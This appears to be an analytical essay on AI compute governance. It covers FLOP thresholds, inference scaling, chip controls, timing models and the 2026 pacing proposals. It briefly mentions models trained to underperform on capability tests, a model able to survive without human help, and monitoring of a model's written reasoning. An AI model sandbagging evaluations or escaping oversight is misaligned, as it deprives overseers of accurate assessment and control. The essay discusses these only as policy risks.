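Any fixed compute threshold goes out of date, but people disagree about whether to raise or lower it. As frontier runs grow, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP covers more ordinary models, and Ansari cites a proposal to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶. But as methods improve, models trained with less compute than the threshold can do what once required more, which is a reason to lower it. The right direction depends on whether the law is meant to cover frontier models or any model above a fixed level of danger.

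The Commission can raise or lower its threshold without new legislation. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* also discusses a threshold in "effective compute", which adjusts for better methods much as economists adjust prices for inflation. But there is no agreed way to calculate it, and estimates of algorithmic progress differ so widely that two honest regulators could get very different answers.

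### Three objections to counting FLOP

A 2025 Epoch AI essay, written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, gives three reasons why training compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do.

First, some FLOP improve a model far more than others. OpenAI's o1 probably took less than 10% more training compute than GPT-4o, the model it was apparently built on. But it scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while GPT-4o scored 48%. On a set of hard competition maths problems, o1 scored 95% and GPT-4o scored 50%. Some of that gain came from longer answers, but Epoch thinks spending the same extra training compute on pre-training would have changed the scores very little.

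A law that adds up all FLOP can therefore cover a weaker model and exempt a stronger one. Suppose one developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training and 9 × 10²⁴ for reasoning training, which puts the total just under California's threshold. Another developer uses 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP for pre-training and none for reasoning training. The second developer has to comply, though its model is probably weaker.

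Epoch's second objection is that rules leave out some of the compute that makes a model good. When a small model is distilled from a larger one, regulators typically count only the small model's training. Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's Phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training the model. The EU counts compute used to generate synthetic data, but President Biden's executive order did not. The usual counts also omit the compute used to train separate models that grade answers during reinforcement learning.

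The third objection is that models can become more capable after training. A model with a web browser and a programming environment can do much more than the same model without them. Claude Code, for instance, makes Anthropic's model a far more capable programmer by giving it tools, with no extra training compute.

Epoch doesn't conclude that governments should stop using compute thresholds. A developer decides roughly how much compute to use before training starts, an auditor can check the figure afterwards, and the figure is comparable across companies. The most capable models will also probably keep coming from the developers that spend the most. Regulators can therefore use a threshold to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, even if they can't use it to predict what those models will be able to do.

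*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* defends compute thresholds in the same way, as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". That scrutiny would consist mainly of capability tests, which measure danger more directly than compute does. But the tests are expensive, there is no standard method, and a developer could train a model to do badly on them. They also come too late to affect the decision to train.

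This reply works well when a threshold covers a harmless model, because the developer loses only some time and money on tests. It works less well when a dangerous model falls below the threshold, because that model may never get the closer look. All three of Epoch's objections describe ways this could happen.

There are some partial remedies:

- **Designation.** The Commission can treat a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk if its capabilities are equivalent. But the Commission has to learn about the model first.
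- **A safety margin.** *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that improvements after training can be worth 5 to 30 times the training compute. If regulators were worried about models equivalent to 10²⁶ FLOP of plain training, they would need a threshold between about 3 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁵. The European threshold is in that range.
- **Rules for developers instead of models.** Ansari's hardware paper describes a loophole in which a company trains a very large model, never releases it, and uses it to teach a smaller model that stays under the threshold. As La Nación describes SB 53, a company falls under it by training, or starting to train, any model above 10²⁶ FLOP, so the hidden model would be enough. A company that learned from somebody else's published model would still escape.

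A training cap can't be justified as a filter that selects runs for closer review, because it bans runs without reviewing them. MIRI has proposed an international agreement with one of the strictest caps. According to *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), it would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and oversight, so the proposal also includes a filter below its cap.

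MIRI's limit is about a five-hundredth of Grok 4's training compute, so training methods would have to become about 500 times more efficient before a developer could train an equally capable model under it. The limit would also stop frontier training in its present form. A government that wants a cap to last has to set it low, which makes it much harder to get other governments to accept.

### What inference scaling does to thresholds

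A training threshold leaves out the compute a developer or user spends on running the finished model. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggests a rule of thumb for comparing the two:

C_eff = C × I^0.7

- C is the model's training compute.
- I is the factor by which somebody increases the inference compute for a task.
- C_eff is the training compute that would have given similar performance without the extra inference.

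Suppose a model took 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is well below both legal thresholds. If its owner uses 10,000 times as much inference compute, by the rule it would perform like a model trained with 10²⁴ × 10^2.8, or about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Ord rounds this to 10²⁷, which is ten times California's threshold.

Governments could try to count inference compute toward the threshold as well, but the same model would then be above it for one user and below it for another. Ord points out that current law regulates dangerous objects, and that counting inference would mean regulating dangerous uses, which is harder.

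In February 2025, Ord thought inference scaling might break the whole approach of governing AI through training-compute thresholds. His revised version from October, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), says only that it complicates the approach. Models with a lot of training compute also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be above the threshold. Methods for using more inference also tend to stop helping after a point. Ord notes that the code of practice for the EU's AI Act already requires developers to account for inference compute, although the threshold itself does not include it.

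Ord's scenario also assumed that pre-training would advance slowly, if at all. OpenAI's figures for 2026 suggest that pre-training has been improving quickly, so a shift from training to inference is happening alongside those improvements.

Ruiloba Portilla tested the argument on published benchmark results. In every period he examined, scores stopped rising once models used more than a certain number of tokens. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given number of tokens. Those models tend to be newer, which could explain some of the difference, but he also compared two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day. The larger one had about nine times the training compute and scored higher at every level of inference.

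He estimates that cutting training compute by a factor of ten takes about 25 times as much inference compute, or 1.4 factors of ten. This matches Ord's rule almost exactly, since 1 divided by 1.4 is about 0.7. But his example implies a smaller increase. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, which is 14 times the 111,000 needed by models trained with about 10²⁵.

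A smaller model also uses less compute per token. If a developer with a tenth of the training compute builds a model about a third of the size, 14 times the tokens might take only about five times the inference compute. A developer could therefore stay a factor of ten below a training compute threshold and make up the difference with a fairly modest increase in inference compute.

Getting around it by a factor of 1,000, as in Ord's example, is much less plausible, because the developer would have to use 10,000 times as much inference before the gains ran out. That limit has been rising, though. Ord notes that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. A regulator could reasonably assume that inference is worth a factor of 10 to 100 today and check that figure every year.

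### Why chip controls may keep their value

The effect on chip controls is less clear. Ord expects export controls, identity checks on cloud customers and monitoring of data centres to become less effective at stopping AI from spreading. Running a model doesn't require one huge cluster, so many more companies can supply the compute.

But he also argues that it will matter less who has a model's weights and more who can get the compute to run it. This suggests that chip controls could still limit how much a country gets out of a model, even one that anybody can download. Suppose a country has enough chips to run a million copies of a model. If the model needs 100 times as much inference to do its best work, the country can run only 10,000 copies at that level. An export control that halves its supply of chips would cut that to 5,000 copies.

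ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20*, named after a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, makes a similar case for tighter controls. It argues that the United States set its rules to limit China's ability to train frontier models, but that using AI widely has become just as important to the competition. If so, a rule based on a chip's usefulness for training could miss chips that run finished models very well. Controls on high-bandwidth memory would matter more, because generating long answers depends heavily on it.

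So the value of chip controls depends on which threat a government fears. Inference scaling makes the controls more valuable against a rival state that wants to run millions of AI workers, because chips become scarcer relative to demand. The controls do little to stop a small group that wants help with a biological weapon, since it needs only a few answers and could rent enough compute to get good ones. Ord notes that inference scaling may even increase this risk, because more models become good enough to help somebody willing to spend a lot on a few questions.

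### An illustrative model of how long a control binds

A control binds in a given year if it is in force and the dependence it relies on still holds. The following model is only an illustration, and its failure rates are invented. It assumes that the dependence has the same chance of failing in every year, however long it has already lasted. The chance that it still holds after t years is then e^(−λt), where λ is the yearly failure rate. Adding up this chance over the time the control is in force gives

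Expected binding years = (e^(−λL) − e^(−λT)) / λ

- L is the number of years before the control starts.
- T is the number of years over which a government judges it.

With T = 10, a control that starts after one year or after three gives these results:

| Failure rate λ | Chance the dependence lasts 10 years | Binding years if it starts after 1 year | If it starts after 3 years | Share lost by waiting |
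|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 61% | 6.9 | 5.1 | 26% |
| 0.15 | 22% | 4.3 | 2.8 | 35% |
| 0.30 | 5% | 2.3 | 1.2 | 48% |

A control is worth less when the dependence it relies on is likely to fail soon, and delaying it loses a larger share of that value. A two-year delay loses about a quarter of the benefit at a failure rate of 0.05 and almost half at 0.30. The delay removes fewer years in which the control binds at the higher rate (1.1 instead of 1.8), because the control would have bound for fewer years in total.

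On this model, people who expect the dependences to fail soon should either set up compute controls quickly or not bother, though some of them conclude that controls can wait. Suppose a control is worth setting up only if it is expected to bind for more than three years. At a failure rate of 0.30, it isn't worth having even if it starts after one year. At 0.05, it is worth having whether it starts after one year or three. At 0.15, it is worth having if it starts after one year (4.3 expected binding years) but not after three (2.8). Acting early also has drawbacks that the model leaves out, such as overhang.

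The realistic failure rate, λ, depends on the control. The earlier estimate of a 6% or 12% chance that a new paradigm ends the dependence on compute within five years corresponds to a λ of only about 0.01 to 0.03. A fixed threshold aimed at a particular capability will fail much sooner, because within a few years ordinary improvements in methods can let developers reach that capability with less compute than the threshold. Giving regulators the power to update the threshold can lower its failure rate.

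A control that relies on two conditions stops working when either one fails. If the failures are independent, their rates add up. A training cap relies on scale, which has a failure rate of 0.05, and on centralised training, which has a failure rate of 0.10, so its combined rate is 0.15. A reporting threshold that relies mainly on scale has a rate of 0.05, and over ten years it binds for about two and a half years longer than the cap.

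Controls also differ in how soon they could start. Ansari's hardware paper rates reporting rules and chip export controls as ready to use now, and software that estimates a chip's location as needing some engineering work. Tamper-resistant counters on the chip, which would record how many operations it performs, need much more of it. Ansari cites an estimate that the counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would then take four more years before enough chips have them.

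That makes L between 5.5 and 8 years. Over a ten-year period, the counters would bind for an expected 1.3 to 3.1 years at a rate of 0.05, and for half a year or less at 0.30. Ten years is a short period for judging something that takes so long to build. Over 20 years, counters that arrived after 5.5 years would bind for about 7.8 years at a rate of 0.05, but only about 0.6 years at 0.30. On-chip counters are a good investment only for somebody who expects the dependences to last.

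### Limits of the model

Dependences usually erode gradually, but the model treats each one as either intact or gone. The formula can still apply, because if a control loses strength steadily at rate λ, the same figures give its total effect, measured in years at full strength. But unlike a sudden failure, gradual erosion gives a government time to tighten or replace the control.

The failures are also correlated. A brain-like learning method would end all three dependences at once, so a government that included this risk in each rate and then added the rates would count it three times. A mixture of controls is also less safe than it looks, because one discovery could defeat them all.

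Benefits also differ from year to year. If AI becomes more dangerous, a binding year in 2034 may be worth more than one in 2027. Suppose the benefit of a binding year grows by 15% a year, compounded continuously, and the failure rate is 0.15. The two effects cancel, so every year has the same expected value, and waiting from year one to year three loses two years out of nine, or 22%, instead of 35%. If the danger is greatest in the next few years, the loss from waiting is larger than the table shows.

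A control can also change its own failure rate. Ansari cites a game-theoretic study by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up the rival's own chip industry, while very loose ones are easy to evade. If a strict rule raised the failure rate λ from 0.05 to 0.15, a control starting after one year would bind for 4.3 years instead of 6.9. The stricter rule would have to do about 60% more good in each of those years to make up the difference.

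## When to impose compute controls

A compute control that starts late may be effective for only a few years, but one that starts early imposes burdens before anyone knows whether it is necessary. Some researchers want governments to act now because governments may not get another chance. Others would wait for better evidence. A third group would prepare registries, chip features and inspection methods now, but use them only after a warning sign.

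### Barnett's case for acting early

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett asks whether governments could still restrain AI later if they came to think the risks were unacceptable. He doesn't argue that they should restrain it today. Under the demanding system he has in mind, states would ban training runs above a compute threshold, move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips. They would also restrict research that made the threshold less effective, and check each other's compliance. People could still run existing models.

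He lists 15 developments that could take this option away, and rates how hard each would be to reverse:

| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Somebody learns to defeat chip monitoring; AI companies gain too much political influence; states refuse inspections; nobody is willing to punish violations |
| Difficult | Existing chips spread too widely to track; chip production spreads; training works across small clusters; limits on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; geopolitics shifts, for instance through a war between the United States and China |
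| Almost impossible | Algorithms keep improving; a new paradigm or inference scaling makes thresholds useless; somebody develops a catastrophically dangerous model; somebody releases one; somebody releases a model that can survive without human help |

The ratings are Barnett's judgement, but the order makes sense. A government can reverse a decision about inspections more easily than anyone can withdraw a training method, which is impossible once thousands of people have read it.

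One development can also lead to another. According to Barnett, eight of the others could lead directly to somebody developing a catastrophically dangerous model. Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because training leaves copies of the weights on many chips and in many saved checkpoints, and no developer knows how to prove to a rival state that it has deleted them all. Governments would then have to monitor inference too, including on small clusters.

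Barnett's most important claim about timing is that governments won't see a point of no return coming. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do before its developer trains it. He therefore wants governments to act before they have clear warnings.

That argument can't be used to set a date. If governments can't tell where the point of no return is, it could be next year, in 20 years or already past, and the same reasoning would justify acting at any time. It supports acting now only if the drawbacks of doing so are small compared with what governments might lose by waiting.

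Most of Barnett's recommendations are fairly cheap. He wants governments to locate existing chips, require location checks on new ones, fund research on monitoring, make developers report what their models can do, and talk to China. Export controls on chipmaking equipment would have larger immediate costs, as would limits on selling AI chips directly to small buyers, who would rent them through the cloud instead. None of these measures would stop algorithms from improving, and he rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. They would mainly slow the developments in the middle row of the table.

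### What governments would gain by waiting

The best argument for waiting to impose compute controls is that slowing AI by a year may be more useful later. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that safety researchers can do more when they have powerful models to study and a clearer idea of what dangerous ones look like. A government that slows AI too early may gain time when researchers can do little with it.

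The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants conditional rules for similar reasons. It wants policymakers to specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to be dangerous. Companies could carry on until they crossed a threshold. Policy would then push them to move chips and staff to safety research or to putting existing AI to use.

Acting now also faces political and legal obstacles. One reader of an essay by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, objected that no American statute mentions compute allocation, frontier training runs or caps on capability, so Congress would have to pass a new law. That makes quick action harder, but is also a reason to start drafting early.

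Compute controls may not be easier to impose later. Barnett expects restraint to become harder as people come to rely on AI and investors build data centres on the assumption that progress will continue. Job losses or a serious case of misuse could instead increase public support for controls. A government that waits is partly betting that this will happen before reliance and investment make controls harder.

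### Using leverage now or saving it

The United States and its allies can cut a country off from advanced chips because they control most of the supply chain. But every time they do so, they give that country another reason to build its own, as Chinese purchases of local chipmaking tools suggest. Some people therefore want to save this leverage for a crisis.

Whether governments benefit from saving their leverage depends on when the crisis comes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leverage would last eight more years if they used it now and 12 if they saved it. Saving it would then help only in a crisis between years eight and 12. The choice would make no difference in an earlier crisis, when they would still have the leverage either way, or in a later one, when they would already have lost it.

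Members of the AI Futures Project put their middle estimates for AI that fully automates software engineering between 2027 and 2030. China probably won't have commercial EUV chips before about 2034. If both dates are roughly right, using the leverage now sacrifices little. Someone who expects the dangerous period to come in the late 2030s has a better reason to save it.

Delaying controls to save leverage also has a drawback, because chips already sold can't be called back. And it works only if the other country feels secure relying on foreign chips. China wanted its own chip industry before the main controls began, and its officials still favoured domestic chips when Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200. The United States has probably lost the chance to make China feel secure about foreign supply, but it could still offer to loosen controls in return for concessions such as inspections.

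### When a pause creates an overhang

Another objection to early limits is that they might only postpone progress. If a government caps training runs while the supply of chips keeps growing, developers could advance suddenly once the cap ends.

AI Impacts argues that this happens only if the cap ends suddenly or developers evade it, and only if developers can catch up with where they would have been without the cap.

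A cap could end suddenly if it expires, a court strikes it down, or a government drops it in alarm at a rival's progress. A gradual end is much safer. Suppose a government holds training runs at 10²⁷ FLOP for two years, when they would otherwise have grown fourfold a year. If the cap then ends suddenly, developers with enough chips could jump to 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If the government instead raises the cap fourfold every six months, training runs would take another two years to return to the old trend. Training compute would still grow faster than it did before the cap, but people would have six months to examine each new generation of models.

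The second condition probably holds only in part. A developer learns how to do a 10²⁸ run partly by doing a 10²⁷ run first. Better models also bring in revenue, attract investors and help with research, and a cap would weaken all of these effects. But one reader of a different AI Impacts post thought AI might be more prone to overhang than most technologies, because its bottleneck may be compute, which gets cheaper during a pause.

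Critics of a pause by one company or country often argue both that there could be a dangerous jump when development resumes and that the paused developer would lose its lead. These objections rely partly on opposite assumptions. There may be a dangerous jump if the developer can catch up quickly, but then it loses little of its lead. If it can only resume at its old pace, it loses ground but there is no jump.

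Overhang is also a much bigger problem for caps on the size of training runs than for limits on chip supply. Under a cap, developers can keep buying chips, and Barnett (2025) found that such caps would probably not slow the discovery of better algorithms very much. A limit on chip supply leaves no idle chips to switch on later. In the model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), it also slows algorithmic progress, because researchers have less compute for experiments.

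The size of an overhang depends mostly on how long a cap lasts and how it ends. The risk of an overhang is therefore only a weak reason to delay a cap, but it is a good reason to plan how the cap will end before imposing it.

### What governments can prepare in advance

The middle position is to build the means of control now and decide later whether to use them. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, call the finished system a "Compute Pause Button". It would need three sets of tools:

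- **Chip features.** Chips could stop after a set number of operations, need a licence that a regulator renews, or refuse to connect to more than a fixed group of other chips.
- **Records.** A global registry would list chips and their owners, sellers would check who their customers are, and each transfer would leave a trace.
- **Legal powers.** Governments would need authority to restrict exports and chip production.

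Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the system to income tax. A tax code sets the rates, employers withhold tax from wages, and auditors check the accounts afterwards. An unenforceable compute limit would be like a tax code with no way to collect the tax, and enforcement without audits would invite cheating. They concede that some of the chip features aren't ready and that there isn't enough political will yet.

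Some of the records would be easy to start. Epoch AI, a nonprofit with no legal powers, already tracks 86 data-centre sites that hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Governments could require owners to report the rest. By Epoch's estimate, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, so American law alone could cover most of it.

Preparation could also make a later pause less disruptive. *How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, August 2026) suggests that an international pause without preparation might require each country to switch off most of its AI chips for a time. If the right equipment were already installed, inspectors could instead confirm that the chips were only running existing models, and companies could keep serving customers.

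The drawback is that governments might prepare controls and then never impose them. The AI Futures Project worries that a government could change its mind, or that people might not agree the trigger had come until AI had passed a more dangerous milestone. Barnett raises the further risk that open preparations could lead states to hide or stockpile chips before any limits began. An early registry would make such stockpiling easier to see.

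### How long new chips take to replace old ones

Chip features need the longest preparation, because they would mostly arrive with new chips. Suppose the world's stock of AI compute doubles every d months, every new chip has the feature, and nobody retires old chips. If the stock starts at 1, it reaches 2^(t/d) after t months, and 1 of that still comes from old chips. The share with the feature is therefore

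1 − 2^(−t/d)

With a doubling time of ten months (d = 10), the share is 75% after 20 months. That doubling time matches an older Epoch AI estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips grew about 2.3-fold a year from 2019.

The latest figures show slightly faster growth. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter doubles every nine months. The total stock grows at the same rate only if that trend continues for long enough, but Epoch also found in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, which gives almost the same doubling time. An earlier Epoch estimate for all the main chip designers, 3.3-fold a year since 2022, gives a doubling time of seven months. The last row of the table shows what would happen if growth slowed to 1.4-fold a year.

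| Doubling time | Share after 12 months | After 20 months | After 36 months | Months to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 70% | 86% | 97% | 23 |
| 9 months | 60% | 79% | 94% | 30 |
| 10 months | 56% | 75% | 92% | 33 |
| 25 months | 28% | 43% | 63% | 83 |

Chip retirements would raise these shares, but not by much at first. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that OpenAI reportedly rents most of its chips on long contracts, so they stay in use for several years.

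Developing the feature also takes time. With a nine-month doubling time, a government that wanted 90% coverage by the end of 2030 would need the feature in every new chip from about mid-2028. That leaves about 18 months for development, the shortest estimate Ansari cites for tamper-resistant counters. If growth in chip production slows around the end of the decade, a government that starts later will wait much longer for the same coverage.

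A high share can also be misleading, because existing chips can't gain a feature that has to be built into the chip. The world had the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and 1% of them, gathered in one place, could match Grok 4's training run in less than three months. Chip features would therefore have to be combined with a search for old chips.

The Chip Security Act now before Congress would start this process only for chips sent abroad, but most AI compute has so far gone to the United States.

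### The pacing proposals of 2026

Several groups proposed limits this year on how fast AI improves. In July, the AI Futures Project proposed the most ambitious plan. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it calls for delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. In the group's scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments did nothing. Semafor reports that people who want faster AI development dismissed the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity.

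In August, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI. The AI Futures Project responded with four options that the United States could adopt alone:

- Companies stop improving their models for a while and use all their compute to serve customers.
- Companies use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research, and publish the results of that research.
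- Companies do AI research only with the help of models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- Companies stay below a level of risk that outside assessors estimate, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month.

None of these options depends on the size of a single training run, so they would still work if developers moved more compute into reinforcement learning and experiments. But auditors would need to see inside the companies. The second option also assumes that research needs a lot of compute. If AI systems could make large advances with very little, the remaining 5% might be enough.

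The group is confident that aggressive pacing should begin once companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Some members think starting now would clearly help, while others think it would be neutral or slightly good. All of them want a moderate trial right away.

Competition with China is one reason to wait before imposing compute controls. The AI Futures Project estimates that if American companies stopped, Chinese ones would take about a year to catch up. The United States can use up that year only once. But if American companies can't protect their models from theft, racing ahead might give China the same models almost immediately, and a slower pace with better security could preserve more of the lead.

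OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a different proposal on 22 November. Developers would agree on a limit based on perplexity and other measurements, and stay within it until they can monitor AI systems better. One possible milestone is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the idea. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Altman connected it to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed in September.

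A perplexity limit would have one clear advantage over a FLOP threshold, which goes out of date as algorithms improve. Better algorithms also lower a model's perplexity, so the limit would catch the improvement. It would not catch gains from reasoning, which OpenAI acknowledges can make a model far more capable without changing its perplexity. Pachocki also warns that as perplexity approaches its unknown minimum, smaller improvements will correspond to larger leaps in ability, so equal reductions in perplexity would become more dangerous.

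The proposal doesn't yet specify a first limit. It also doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to Reuters, as cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) reply for the AI Futures Project in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They examine a simple version of the proposal, in which companies train no models with lower perplexity for at least a few months. They think this would be good, but worse than other ways of pacing AI.

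A company could cheat on a perplexity test by training a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would score terribly, because perplexity becomes infinite if a model gives no chance to something that appears in the test. Auditors would easily spot that trick but might miss subtler ones. Post-training is another gap. Larsen and colleagues think a company may already be able to turn one of today's pre-trained models into a superhuman AI researcher through post-training alone.

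Their main worry about a perplexity limit is overhang, a stock of better algorithms that researchers would keep finding but their companies couldn't fully use. Thieves could steal these algorithms, or a company that broke the agreement could apply them all at once.

A perplexity limit would delay more progress than a FLOP cap, leaving a larger jump when it was lifted. In the earlier example, developers could increase training compute 16-fold after a two-year FLOP cap, but they could already use better algorithms while staying under the cap. If algorithms improved threefold a year, a two-year perplexity limit would also hold back a ninefold gain from algorithms, making the combined jump up to 144-fold. The perplexity limit would also restrain AI more while it was in force. Larsen and colleagues would reduce the overhang by limiting algorithmic research too, which would be harder to check than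 a test score.

They still support the proposal. They think an overhang is harmful on balance only if the later burst of progress does more harm than the earlier delay did good, and that governments or companies might lift the limit slowly or never. That seems right as long as somebody plans for the end of the limit, which the current proposal does not do.

### Signs that should change the timing

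A trigger is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond before the danger arrives. In an AI Futures Project example, AI goes from fully automating coding to beating top experts at nearly everything in 18 months. That might be enough time to enforce a rule on how companies use their compute, if auditors were already in place. A new chip feature would reach only about 75% of the world's compute in that time, even if chipmakers had it ready on the first day. Chipmakers therefore have to start adding such features well before the trigger.

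The most urgent sign is AI speeding up AI research. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes that companies without protective measures pause once AI has plausibly made software progress twice as fast as it was in 2020–23. METR found that Anthropic was improving its AI twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of its own AI, which suggests that at least one company may have reached that point. Forethought also warns that fully automating AI research could bring dramatic advances within months, even without more chips. If so, limits on new chips would come too late to help much.

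Several other signs are already measurable:

| Sign | Latest reading | Act sooner if | Wait longer if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models' lag behind the frontier | Less than six months in two cases from 2025 | The lag shrinks | The lag grows |
| Largest decentralised run | About 1/1,000 of Grok 4's compute | It gains on the frontier | It stops growing |
| Growth of AI compute | Doubles about every nine months | More chips go to owners nobody tracks | Most new chips go to known data centres |
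| State of inspection methods | Early designs and prototypes | Methods work and states agree to use them | Methods fail in trials |

Failed trials of inspection methods would be a reason to delay the controls that rely on them while continuing the research.

Some developments would justify a different control. If China began making high-bandwidth memory in volume, the United States would have less time to use its export controls and would gain less from them. It might do better to trade the controls for an agreement on inspections while China still wanted foreign chips. If a developer scaled up current methods severalfold without getting a better model, FLOP thresholds would lose much of their purpose, and governments would do better to focus on testing models directly.
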